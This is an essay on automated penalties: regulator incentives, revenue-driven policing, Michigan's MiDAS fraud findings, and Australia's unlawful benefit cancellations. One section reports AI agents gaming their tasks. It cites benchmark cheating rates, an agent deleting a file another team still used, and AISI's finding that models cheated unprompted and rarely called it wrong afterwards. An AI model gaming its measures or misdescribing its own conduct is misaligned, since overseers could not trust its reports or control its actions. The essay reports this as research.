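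Ni and colleagues simulated how money launderers adapt to a regulator, using 1.4 million synthetic transactions over ten days and keeping the last two days for testing. When the regulator froze accounts above a fixed score, the launderers split their payments by a factor of 2.3 and made them 35 per cent less often, and detection got 13.7 per cent worse. Under the mechanism that Ni and colleagues propose, the launderers barely adapted, and detection got only 1.2 per cent worse.

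The mechanism gives banks credit, such as lower regulatory penalties, for accurate warnings. If a bank reports a probability *r* that a payment is illegal, and *y* is 1 if it turns out to be illegal and 0 if not, the bank's score is

1 − (r − y)².

A bank that believes the probability is 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.79 if it reports that figure, but only 0.75 if it reports 50 per cent. Reporting its true belief always gives the highest expected score. Credit builds up over every period before the authorities confirm the case, so an early warning earns more than a late one.

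Banks need this encouragement because honest reports can lead to costly investigations and drive away customers. Ni and colleagues prove that if competition is intense enough, voluntary sharing without rewards is worse than no sharing, because banks understate their suspicions and the combined model becomes less reliable than each bank's own.

The proof shows only that full and honest sharing by every bank, which the model calls mandated sharing, can do worse than the proposed mechanism. Despite the paper's title, it does not cover real mandates, which could force banks to send reports without making them candid and so might turn out more like voluntary sharing. In the simulations, the mechanism reached 87 per cent of the best possible welfare, compared with 56 per cent for mandated sharing and 54 per cent for no sharing.

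The proof depends heavily on its assumptions, including that intense competition makes reports uninformative and that distorted reports lead to worse detection than no sharing. Ni and colleagues defend these assumptions with a simplified model, but one of their own tests gave evidence against the second. When they scaled down the banks' reports by a fifth, sharing still detected laundering slightly better than no sharing. They imposed that distortion themselves, so the simulation doesn't show how much banks would distort their reports if they could choose.

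Better detection also meant more false alarms. At the simulation's error rates, if 100 of 10,000 payments were illegal, banks working alone would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag about 280 legal payments. With honest sharing, they would catch 90 and wrongly flag about 560.

When the regulator in this model freezes an account, it also loses data, because it can no longer see whom the owner pays. Patrols in the Oakland simulation added data instead. In a separate simulation, freezing every suspicious account immediately prevented 49 per cent of the losses, while a policy of watching some well-connected accounts for longer prevented 79 per cent. Ni and colleagues point out that launderers who understood this policy would have a reason to route their money through well-connected accounts.

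### An adjuster that could edit the count

The planner in the AI Economist can only set seven tax rates. A city might instead give an AI agent built on a language model access to the cameras and the database of violations, and tell it to reduce the number of recorded violations. The agent could then cheat by marking old tickets as errors or by leaving a camera that records many violations out of the report.

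Researchers have measured how often AI agents cheat in this way, though not on legal tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, includes a test of 20 models in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

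If these rates carried over to speeding fines and 100 cities each ran an agent four times a year, the agents would cheat in about 3 of the 400 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra and about 250 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The real rates could be higher or lower, since none of the scenarios involved setting a penalty. Human officials also manipulate figures, but there is no comparable rate for them.

An agent's own account of its conduct may be a weak check on that conduct. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating, defined as breaking the test's rules, when it tested models' hacking skills. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models cheated without being prompted to, and when the testers asked them about it afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI regards its cheating rates as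 minimum estimates because the software that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases.

### From simulated people to real ones

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also tested their taxes on people. They recruited Americans online, in two batches of just under 60 each, to play the house-building game in groups of four for real money. The taxes followed a fixed schedule that had worked well with simulated workers. This schedule did about as well as Saez's formula on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. It beat every alternative on a measure of wellbeing that gave more weight to the poorest players.

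This is better evidence than most simulations have, but the researchers had to change the game for human players. They removed trading because they couldn't design a trading screen that people found usable, and they cut the income brackets to a third of their size because people earned less than the simulated workers had. Players also did things that the simulated workers had not, such as trapping rivals in corners and blocking their way to materials.

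Simulations are most useful for finding faults. Historical records don't show how people would respond to a tax schedule that nobody has tried. If simulated workers learn to avoid tax by earning in alternate years, accountants will probably notice the same loophole, and lawmakers can close it before the tax takes effect. Success in simulation is weaker evidence than failure, because the test covers only the responses that the designers made possible. For example, simulated drivers can't buy plate covers unless a programmer has included them, and a simulation may leave out the guilt that parents feel about collecting a child late.

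The size of a simulated gain means little outside the simulation, and Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". A simulation can't discover what an offender deserves, because its designers must put a value on that before the planner starts. Whoever chooses such values has a lot of power over the result. Zheng and colleagues warned that someone could manipulate a future version of their system to increase inequality and then hide that choice behind the AI's results.

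## When enforcers gain from the penalties they set

The planner in the AI Economist returned all the tax it collected. Many real enforcers keep the fines they collect or work for a city that does, which gives them a second measured outcome to pursue, revenue. A city that wants more revenue will set different fines for the same drivers than one that wants fewer violations.

### The fine that raises the most money

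In the speeding example, where cameras catch one speeder in five, the share of drivers who speed falls in a straight line as the fine rises, and reaches zero at 500 dollars. If *F* is the fine that stops everyone, *f* the actual fine and *p* the chance of being caught, the city collects an average of

R = p × f × (1 − f / F)

from each driver on each trip. A higher fine brings in more from every speeder caught, but leaves fewer speeders to catch. The two effects balance where the slope of *R* is zero, which gives

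1 − 2f / F = 0, so f = F / 2.

A fine of 250 dollars therefore raises the most money. At that level, half of drivers still speed, and the city collects 2,500 dollars from every 100 drivers. A city that wanted to minimise violations would charge 500 dollars and collect nothing. Revenue is also a poor measure of safety, because the city would collect 1,600 dollars per 100 drivers with a fine of either 100 or 400 dollars, although four times as many people would speed at the lower fine.

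In the car-park model, an administrator who wanted revenue chose the highest fine allowed and then cut back the checks until people offended again. The city could do the same by switching off half its cameras. With a fine of 500 dollars and one speeder in ten caught, half of drivers speed and the city again collects 2,500 dollars, but it spends less on running the cameras.

This calculation leaves out the harm that speeding does. If each speeding trip does 20 dollars of harm, the deterrence formula *h*/*p* gives a fine of 100 dollars, so the revenue-maximising fine is too high. If each trip does 80 dollars of harm, the formula gives 400 dollars, so the revenue-maximising fine is too low. *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019) describes a model by Nuno Garoupa and Daniel Klerman with a similar result. In their model, a government that enforces the law for revenue prosecutes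 minor offences more than one that cares about social welfare. It prosecutes major offences less, because it doesn't want to deter crimes that bring in revenue.

### Tickets, arrests and budget deficits

American data suggest that enforcement responds to budgets. *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror* (Garrett and Wagner, 2009) studied traffic tickets in 96 North Carolina counties from 1990 to 2003. Counties issued significantly more tickets in the year after their revenue fell, but did not issue fewer after it rose. The paper estimates that when revenue was shrinking, a 10 per cent faster decline raised the growth rate of tickets by 6.4 per cent, so growth of 5 per cent a year would become about 5.3 per cent. The effect in any one year is modest, but the increases accumulate if tickets don't fall again when revenue recovers.

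*Political Economy at Any Speed* looked at individual traffic stops in 350 Massachusetts municipalities. The less a town collected in property tax, the more likely its officers were to fine a driver, and the larger the fine.

Under civil asset forfeiture, police in the United States can seize cash or a car that they suspect is connected to a crime, and the owner often has to sue to get it back. In most states, the police department keeps much or all of the proceeds. One Missouri police chief described the money as "kind of like pennies from heaven". Makowsky and colleagues examined arrest records from 36 states between 2002 and 2012. In 31 of these states, police could keep at least half of what they seized.

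A county short of money may also cut its police force, so simply comparing deficits with arrests would be misleading. The researchers tested whether deficits affected arrests differently in states where police could keep seized property. The effect did differ in those states for drug and drink-driving arrests of Black and Hispanic people, but not of white people. For prostitution arrests, this difference appeared in all three groups.

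Makowsky and colleagues estimate that where police could not keep forfeiture proceeds, a deficit larger by 10 per cent of the budget was associated with about 12 per cent fewer drug arrests of Black people. Where police could keep the proceeds, the number of these arrests hardly changed. Forfeiture may therefore have protected these arrests from budget cuts more than it added new ones, although the researchers describe the pattern as arrests rising with deficits. Under either interpretation, the money affected whom the police arrested.

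An LSE blog article (2023) reports that police write more tickets when their city needs revenue and can keep it. It also notes evidence that officers under financial pressure ticket wealthier, white drivers, who are more likely to pay, so the burden does not always fall on the same group. *Traffic tickets can be profitable, and fairness isn’t the bottom line* (The Conversation, 2023) reports that judges in cities with deficits often raise more money by adding penalties to unpaid tickets.

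Collecting revenue also takes time away from other police work, as the multitask model would predict. *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service* (Goldstein, Sances and You, 2020) found that police in cities more dependent on fees and fines solved a smaller share of violent and property crimes. Most American cities depend little on fees and fines, but Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, cites a 2019 count of more than 580 municipalities that got at least a tenth of their budget from fines, fees and other court revenue, including 80 that got more than half.

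### Revenue targets in Ferguson

In August 2014, a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, a city of about 21,000 people, shot and killed Michael Brown. Federal investigators then interviewed half the city's officers and read more than 35,000 pages of police records. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Investigation of the Ferguson Police Department* (2015) concluded that the city had made revenue the priority of its law enforcement.

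The city budgeted for $1.92 million in fines and fees in 2012 and collected $2.11 million. It made $2.11 million the target for 2013, collected $2.46 million, and then set a target of $2.63 million for 2014. People were applying an adjustment rule by email, and the rule only ever raised the target. By 2015 the city expected fines and fees to supply 23 per cent of its general revenue, up from 12 per cent in 2010.

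The pressure reached individual officers. In March 2010 the finance director warned the police chief that collections would be hard to raise "unless ticket writing ramps up significantly". Supervisors posted each officer's ticket count inside the station and considered it when deciding promotions, and some officers competed to write the most citations in a single stop. Between mid-2010 and mid-2014, the annual number of citations rose by nearly half, while charges for assault, drunk driving and stealing stayed about the same.

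The municipal court was part of the police department and its staff reported to the police chief, so it was poorly placed to restrain the police. In 2013 it issued more than 9,000 arrest warrants, largely in cases that began with minor violations. One woman who parked illegally in 2007 received a $151 fine plus fees. She was homeless at times and missed payments and court dates, and each time she missed one, the court added a new charge. By the end of 2014 she had spent six days in jail and paid $550, and she still owed $541.

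Black people made up 67 per cent of Ferguson's population but received 90 per cent of the citations. Differences in driving do not easily explain this, because the racial disparity in speeding citations was 48 per cent larger when officers relied on something other than radar or laser, such as their own visual estimate. The Justice Department found that racial bias was also at work, so the revenue targets do not fully explain what happened. No software was involved, but an automated system could have pursued the same targets without the emails.

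### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to make automated fraud findings, which determined who owed penalties. State law set the penalty at two to four times the overpaid benefits, depending on the amount, so the software did not tune its size. The penalties went into an account that could fund the agency's administration.

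*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the process. When an employer's wage records did not match a person's benefit claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. If the person did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS found them guilty of intentional fraud by default. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the person denied any intent to deceive, because the software could not assess intent. MiDAS then issued a bill. If nobody appealed within 30 days and the debt remained unpaid, it moved to seize tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of the person's wages.

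Many people never saw the questionnaire, because they had stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked their accounts. One of them, Patti Jo Cahoo, collected benefits in 2013. In 2015 the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 and added a penalty of $28,380. Her former employer had said she quit, and she had not answered the questionnaire.

Another common error came from averaging wages over a quarter. A worker might earn 5,200 dollars in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose her job, and honestly claim benefits for the other nine. Her wages average 400 dollars a week over the whole quarter, so she appears to have worked while claiming. Averaging caused 72 per cent of the reversals in one batch of cases that staff had handled alongside the computer, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud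 determinations* (2017).

In its first review, of about 22,000 cases that MiDAS had decided, the agency found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
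| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had been overpaid but had not committed fraud. They might have owed the overpayment, but not a penalty of up to four times that amount.

Automation explains part of this failure. The software could not distinguish a mistake from a lie, and it produced accusations far faster than anyone could check them. It also removed a human check. A consulting firm had advised the agency to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination" because the penalty seemed too harsh, much as judges had seemed reluctant in Connecticut. The firm also recommended that an examiner review the computer's decisions, but most were never reviewed. Investigators may have prevented many errors in the cases they received, although those cases might have been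 stronger to begin with.

People had written the bad rules, though, and staff who applied them by hand also got many cases wrong. The agency chose to treat silence as fraud, and it adopted wage averaging on its consultants' advice. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the same court recorded an agency lawyer's testimony that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody acted on his advice. When the US Department of Labor objected to automated findings in September 2015, the agency's director had already switched them off, but she still disputed the department's reading of the regulations.

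The role of money is harder to establish. *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (Gielczyk, 2019), a briefing for Michigan's legislature, shows that the account's annual revenue rose from $26.7 million in the year before MiDAS to $61.0 million in the 2015–16 fiscal year. This revenue includes penalties on employers, and nobody knows how much of it came from people wrongly accused. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) says annual penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million, but these figures don't match the legislature's accounts and may describe the fund's balance.

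The agency had a financial reason to find fraud, but it spent only about 1.1 million dollars from the account in each of the two fiscal years when MiDAS was making automated findings, and the rest accumulated. This gives little support to the idea that the agency designed MiDAS to fund its own operations. The wider state government later came to rely on the money. In 2015 lawmakers allowed the money to be used for job training, and in the 2017–18 fiscal year it replaced 14.5 million dollars of general state funding. The agency clearly faced no penalty for being wrong, and until the courts stepped in, a false accusation that nobody answered brought in as much money as a true one.

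The agency refunded about $20.8 million after its reviews. A 2017 settlement required the state to suspend collection and re-examine the automated findings. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could sue the state for damages if it took their property without due process. Grant Bauserman had appealed a $19,910 bill on time, but the agency still took his tax refund before admitting that he owed nothing. His class action settled for $20 million in 2024.

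Nobody at the agency had to pay personally. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Justia, 2023), a federal appeals court held that the agency's supervisors had not violated any clearly established law. Two of the contractors settled for a total of $180,000, Gilman reports. Michigan has since reduced its fraud penalties and banned findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

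### Officials who change the count

Enforcers can also have a reason to record fewer offences. In 2008 and 2009, Adrian Schoolcraft, a police officer in Brooklyn, secretly recorded supervisors at his precinct. They demanded more summonses and street stops, which made officers look productive, but discouraged reports of serious crime, which made the precinct look less safe. An internal New York police investigation concluded in 2010 that the precinct had deliberately under-reported crime, including by classifying serious offences as minor ones.

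In 2014 the *Los Angeles Times* found that the city's police had recorded nearly 1,200 violent crimes as minor offences in a single year. That November, the police inspectorate for England and Wales estimated that forces failed to record 19 per cent of the crimes reported to them, or about 800,000 a year. The inspectors pointed to heavy workloads and weak supervision, while a parliamentary committee had earlier blamed numerical targets. A system that adjusted penalties according to recorded crime would have counted the missing crimes as deterred.

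Changing the timing of traffic lights is an even easier way to change the number of violations. When researchers in Philadelphia lengthened the yellow light by about a second at two junctions, red-light running fell by 36 per cent before any camera was installed. A city that shortened its yellow lights would presumably get more violations, and more fines, from the same drivers.

Chicago came close to this in 2014. The city set its yellow lights to three seconds, but small electrical variations made some slightly shorter, and its camera contractor had been rejecting tickets from those. When a new contractor took over, the city told it to accept tickets from yellow lights as short as 2.9 seconds. The city's inspector general found that the lower limit had produced about 77,000 extra tickets, worth $7.7 million, and the city went back to the old limit. The timing of the lights had not changed,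 and the case does not prove that officials lowered the limit for the money. Intent is hard to show in such cases because a badly timed light may be a mistake.

### Fines that pay for enforcement

There are reasonable arguments for letting fines fund enforcement. People who break the rules pay for it instead of every taxpayer, and a town with a small budget can still afford to police its roads. Becker preferred fines to prison for many offences partly because a fine only transfers money, while prison uses up resources.

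Cameras that raise money can also save lives. In a 2010 review of research by the Cochrane Collaboration, all 28 studies that measured crashes near speed cameras reported a fall, ranging from 8 to 49 per cent. Many of the studies were only moderate quality, and regression to the mean probably explains part of some of the larger falls, but the Norwegian study that corrected for it still found a clear fall in injury crashes. The evidence for red-light cameras is weaker. Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher studied Houston, where voters had the cameras removed in 2010, and found that angle collisions rose and rear-end collisions fell after the removal, with no clear change in total crashes.

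Tickets that officers write because their town needs money may still prevent crashes. In *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents* (2011), Makowsky and Stratmann used budget shortfalls in Massachusetts towns to separate the effect of ticketing from the tendency of police to write more tickets where roads are dangerous. They found that the additional tickets reduced crashes and injuries. However, a town that wanted only revenue would have no reason to stop at the number of tickets that safety required.

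Britain tried to fund speed cameras from fines while removing most of the incentive to issue more of them. From 2000 to 2007, local partnerships of police and councils could use fines to recover the cost of running the cameras. Any surplus went to the Treasury, so a partnership gained nothing from further tickets once it had covered its costs. Partnerships also had to put most cameras where there had been serious crashes, and make them visible to drivers. A government-commissioned evaluation in 2005 found 42 per cent fewer people killed or seriously injured at the camera sites, although part of that fall was regression to the mean.

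## What the law requires of automated penalties

Britain limited how much its speed-camera partnerships could gain from fines. Most legal limits on penalties apply regardless of whether the enforcer gains from them, but when software imposes the penalties, these limits protect people only if the software follows them. In 2022, Australia's Parliament changed the law on benefit penalties, but nobody updated the software, and it kept cancelling payments unlawfully for more than two years.

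### Australia's ladder of penalties

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in July 2018, penalises people claiming unemployment benefits who repeatedly fail to complete required tasks, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is in charge of the policy. The agency Services Australia pays the benefits and imposes the penalties, while outside contractors, known as providers, set most people's tasks and record their failures.

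The framework automatically escalates penalties in steps. The steps below come from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a report by the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies.

| Recorded failure | Consequence |
|---|---|
| First without a valid reason | One demerit, and a move from the "Green Zone" to the "Warning Zone" |
| Third demerit | Interview with the provider about whether the tasks are suitable |
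| Fifth demerit | Assessment by Services Australia; anyone it finds capable of the tasks enters the "Penalty Zone" |
| First in the Penalty Zone without a reasonable excuse | Loss of one week's payment |
| Second in the Penalty Zone | Loss of two weeks' payment |
| Third in the Penalty Zone | Cancellation, with a four-week wait and a new application |

People who turn out to be unable to do their tasks return to the Green Zone. Others must comply fully for six months to leave the Warning Zone and for three months to leave the Penalty Zone. A person with a partner, paid the 2025 rate of 715 Australian dollars a fortnight, would lose about 2,500 dollars over the three penalties.

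The software automates the ladder by counting one person's failures and applying the next penalty on the list. The ladder is not tuned to a measured outcome, because the software doesn't adjust the size of the penalties according to how many people find work or miss appointments.

### From "must" to "may"

Until 8 April 2022, the Social Security (Administration) Act required officials to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone in the Penalty Zone who failed again without a reasonable excuse. An amendment that took effect that day replaced "must" with "may", so an official who rejected an excuse also had to decide whether the penalty was appropriate. It might not be appropriate for someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

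The software worked as before. A Services Australia officer judged the person's excuse and, if it was not good enough, recorded a failure. The system then immediately cancelled the payment. Although an officer was involved in every case, nobody considered the question Parliament had added.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, before DEWR paused them on 4 July 2024. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected but about 16 per cent of those using the employment service. After the pause, the system cancelled the payments of another 45 people who should have kept them. It used a separate section of the Act, which covers people who don't re-engage within four weeks of a suspension notice. DEWR paused cancellations under that section in September 2024.

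Asking the missing question would often have changed the result. DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion properly. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, or about two thirds, and 604 of them had received an average of about 1,445 dollars. These figures are a rough estimate of the difference the discretion would have made, because DEWR was reconstructing decisions up to three years old. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considered the approach unfair. All the cancellations were unlawful, and people who disagreed with DEWR's review had to find old evidence to correct the government's mistake.

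### Why the checks missed it

Services Australia and DEWR both believed the amendment described what they already did. In April 2021, when the bill was in draft, Services Australia asked DEWR what removing "must" would change and said a meeting about it was "critically important". DEWR answered that the bill would support existing processes, not alter them, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. DEWR's policy staff assumed the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording.

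The quality checks were based on the same belief. DEWR tested whether its software followed the department's business rules, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman could not confirm that anyone had tested it against the Act. Services Australia had a system for finding decisions that the law didn't support, but it was unlikely to flag these cancellations while the agency assumed they were lawful. Other checks covered whether officers had judged excuses properly, but an officer could do so and still trigger an unlawful cancellation.

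Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department received draft advice in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until July, and it made no public announcement at the time. In February 2025, Services Australia was still warning people by letter that their next failure could lead to cancellation.

Two software faults also kept a total of 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long. DEWR found the first in April 2020 and released a fix in 2023, but the fix caused a new fault that led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the system in June 2025 and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound.

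Parliament anticipated some of these problems in the 2022 amendments, which also required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework with rules on natural justice, human rights, transparency, bias, privacy and accessibility. The amendments set no deadline. DEWR drafted the rules but held them back after a royal commission reported in 2023 on Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme that, like Michigan's MiDAS, wrongly accused benefit claimants by averaging their income. According to DEWR, the rules were still a draft after a public consultation closed in September 2026.

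The case shows that software can drift from the law without learning anything. The gap opened in a single day because the statute changed and the code did not. A learning regulator would change its own code, perhaps every week, even under the same statute. Testing it against written business rules would then be even less useful, because the software would be following rules it had generated itself.

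### The restart of October 2026

DEWR brought back two parts of the framework on 26 October 2026. It can again suspend payments to people who refuse a suitable job, and cancel payments to people who don't do what is needed to end a suspension within four weeks. The ladder's own penalties, from the loss of one week's payment to cancellation after a third failure, remain on hold, and DEWR expects them to return in early 2027. *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (Duggan, 2026), a statement by the head of the department, repeats a government commitment to involve people in key decisions and to apply discretion properly where the law requires it.

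Before the restart, DEWR deleted all recorded failures and lifted all current suspensions. It corrected the software's calculation of the four weeks, which had cut some people's time short by two days, and rewrote its notices to explain what people must do and how to request a review. Anyone who now commits a failure has five business days to give a valid reason or re-engage before a suspension begins.

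Welfare groups objected to the restart, complaining that the government had not shown how it had dealt with unfair and unlawful decisions (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). The four-week rule also affects far more people than the ladder did. According to The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the returning rules in a single year before the pause. In *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026), the same group says these cancellations can happen "without human oversight". Before suspending a payment, providers must now declare that they are satisfied the person refused a job, but DEWR's list of improvements includes no similar step before a cancellation.

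### Penalties that change after the offence

Australia's penalties were fixed in size, but when a penalty changes with data, each new amount must also be lawful. Most democracies have similar limits, though the details vary. The leading cases below are mainly American and European.

An offender usually can't receive a heavier penalty than the one in force at the time of the offence. The US Supreme Court applied this rule to a recommended penalty that had increased in *Peugh v. United States* (2013). Marvin Peugh committed bank fraud in 1999 and 2000, when federal sentencing guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison. By the time a judge sentenced him, a newer edition recommended 70 to 87 months, and he received 70. The Court ruled five to four that using the newer range was unconstitutional, even though judges were free to depart from the guidelines. The same rule could apply when software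 only recommends a higher penalty, if officials usually follow its recommendations.

In the city whose speeding counts arrive a quarter late, the fine is 200 dollars in the second quarter and 300 in the third. A driver caught on the last day of the second quarter owes 200 dollars, even if the ticket arrives weeks later. The city therefore has to keep every past schedule and a record of exactly when each took effect. It also has to publish each new fine before charging it. The law generally requires only that people could have found out the penalty, so the many Queensland drivers who didn't know about the new fines still had to pay them.

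A formula penalty may be harder to reconcile with this principle. A hospital can't know what its readmissions will cost until Medicare calculates the median for its peers, after the patients have gone home. That uncertainty would be hard to accept in a criminal fine, but American courts apply the constitutional ban only to punishment, and they rarely overrule a legislature that has called a measure civil. European judges look more at the substance. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a 60-mark traffic fine was criminal for the purposes of the right to a fair trial, although Germany had reclassified such offences as administrative.

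### Fines that grow too large

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution bans excessive fines. The leading case is *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), about a man who tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash without declaring it. The money was lawfully his, and he intended to use it to repay a debt. The government sought to take all of it. The Supreme Court held that a fine is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence, and that taking the full amount would have been. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the Court confirmed that the ban also applies to states, and therefore to cities.

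This test can conflict with the economics of deterrence. The formula *f* = *h*/*p* sets a fine at twenty times the harm if only one offence in twenty is punished, while the court considers how serious this offence was. An adjustment rule that keeps raising the fine because drivers don't respond is even harder to defend, since the offence is no worse than it was last year.

In practice, the constitutional limit is high. Judges usually defer to the legislature's view of what an offence deserves, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether judges must consider what the offender can afford. A $500 fine might ruin a driver and still be far from grossly disproportional. For most tuned penalties, the effective limit will be the statutory maximum.

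### Equal treatment

A system that learns from enforcement records may penalise one group more than another without using race or any other protected characteristic. Whether this is unlawful depends heavily on the country. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court considered a study of more than 2,000 murder cases in Georgia. After adjusting for many other factors, the study found that defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing Black people. The Court assumed that the study was sound but upheld Warren McCleskey's sentence by five votes to four, because he had not proved that anyone intended to discriminate in his case.

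Software has no intentions, so under this approach someone challenging a tuned fine would have to show that the people who built or kept the system wanted the disparity. For example, the IRS program that selected Black taxpayers for audits so often would be hard to challenge on constitutional grounds, because its designers were looking for wrongly claimed credits. Some American statutes prohibit practices with unequal effects, but only in particular fields, such as employment.

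The European Court of Human Rights gives statistics more weight. *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007) concerned Roma children in Ostrava, who were far more likely than other children to be placed in schools for pupils with learning difficulties. The Court held that reliable figures could be enough to presume indirect discrimination, which the government then had to justify. A European city whose fines rose fastest in one ethnic group's neighbourhoods might have to defend its choice of data, even if nobody had meant any harm.

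### Who may set the penalty

Legislatures often let another body set penalties within limits. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the US Supreme Court allowed Congress to delegate this task to the Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines later at issue in *Peugh v. United States*. Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle" by listing the purposes of sentencing and the factors to consider, and it kept control of the maximum sentences. It also receives the commission's amendments at least 180 days before they take effect, so it can reject them.

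A council that told software to minimise recorded violations would certainly have supplied a clear principle, but the case doesn't decide whether a legislature could give a program the same power as the commission, which consists of people who weigh several purposes and explain their choices. The 180 days would also be hard to fit into a system that changes fines every week. It would be safer for the legislature to set a range and name an official to adopt each new schedule, since the official would then exercise the power and could answer for it.

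Australian courts have not yet settled whether a person must exercise a discretion, so the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies not to automate any discretion without independent legal advice. Section 6A of the social security Act lets the head of DEWR use computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as that person's own. This gave the department power to automate, but it did not remove the duty to consider whether a cancellation was appropriate. Where no such section applies, a computer's output may not be a decision at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him off most of the interest he owed. A majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter did not bind the tax office, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding.

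### Reasons and appeal

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the classic case on taking away benefits, the US Supreme Court ruled that New York could not stop a person's welfare payments without first giving reasons and a hearing. A later appeal was not enough for people who depended on the money to eat. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards against the cost to the government.

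These cases don't bind Australia, but they help in judging its framework. In the Penalty Zone, the system suspended payments as soon as a provider reported a failure, while people lower on the ladder had five business days to respond. The risk of error was high. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 provider-reported failures in the Penalty Zone and overturned 27 per cent after talking to the person. The most common reasons were medical conditions and confusion about the requirement, such as going to the right appointment at the wrong time. Allowing five business days to respond might have prevented a suspension for each of these roughly 4,900 overturned failures.

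People also had little to base an appeal on. The standard cancellation letter gave no reason beyond the lack of a reasonable excuse, and the right to a review appeared in small print at the end. People could not seek a review of the five demerits that led to the Penalty Zone, or of Services Australia's assessment that they were capable of the tasks. That assessment was worth contesting, since in one three-month period Services Australia found that 51 per cent of the people it assessed could not meet their requirements, mostly because they disclosed something new. People less able to speak up for themselves were more likely to enter the Penalty Zone. The department accepted the recommendations that applied to it (DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report*, 2025).

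Software that learns which fines reduce violations would make it harder to give reasons for a penalty. An officer can explain why an illness did not count as an excuse, but the actual reason for a 240-dollar fine might be that the software had recorded fewer violations at 240 dollars than at 220. A driver could check that the software had applied the schedule of fines correctly, but would struggle to argue that the schedule itself was wrong.

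### Uber and the ban on purely automated decisions

European law also limits automation itself. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A country can therefore authorise fully automated fines if its law protects the people who receive them. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

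In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over the automatic deactivation of drivers' accounts, the largest penalty so far for breaking this rule. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, explains that the software deactivated accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". Drivers who lost their accounts could not earn money through Uber. The deactivations were private sanctions, not legal penalties, but Article 22 also applies to public authorities.

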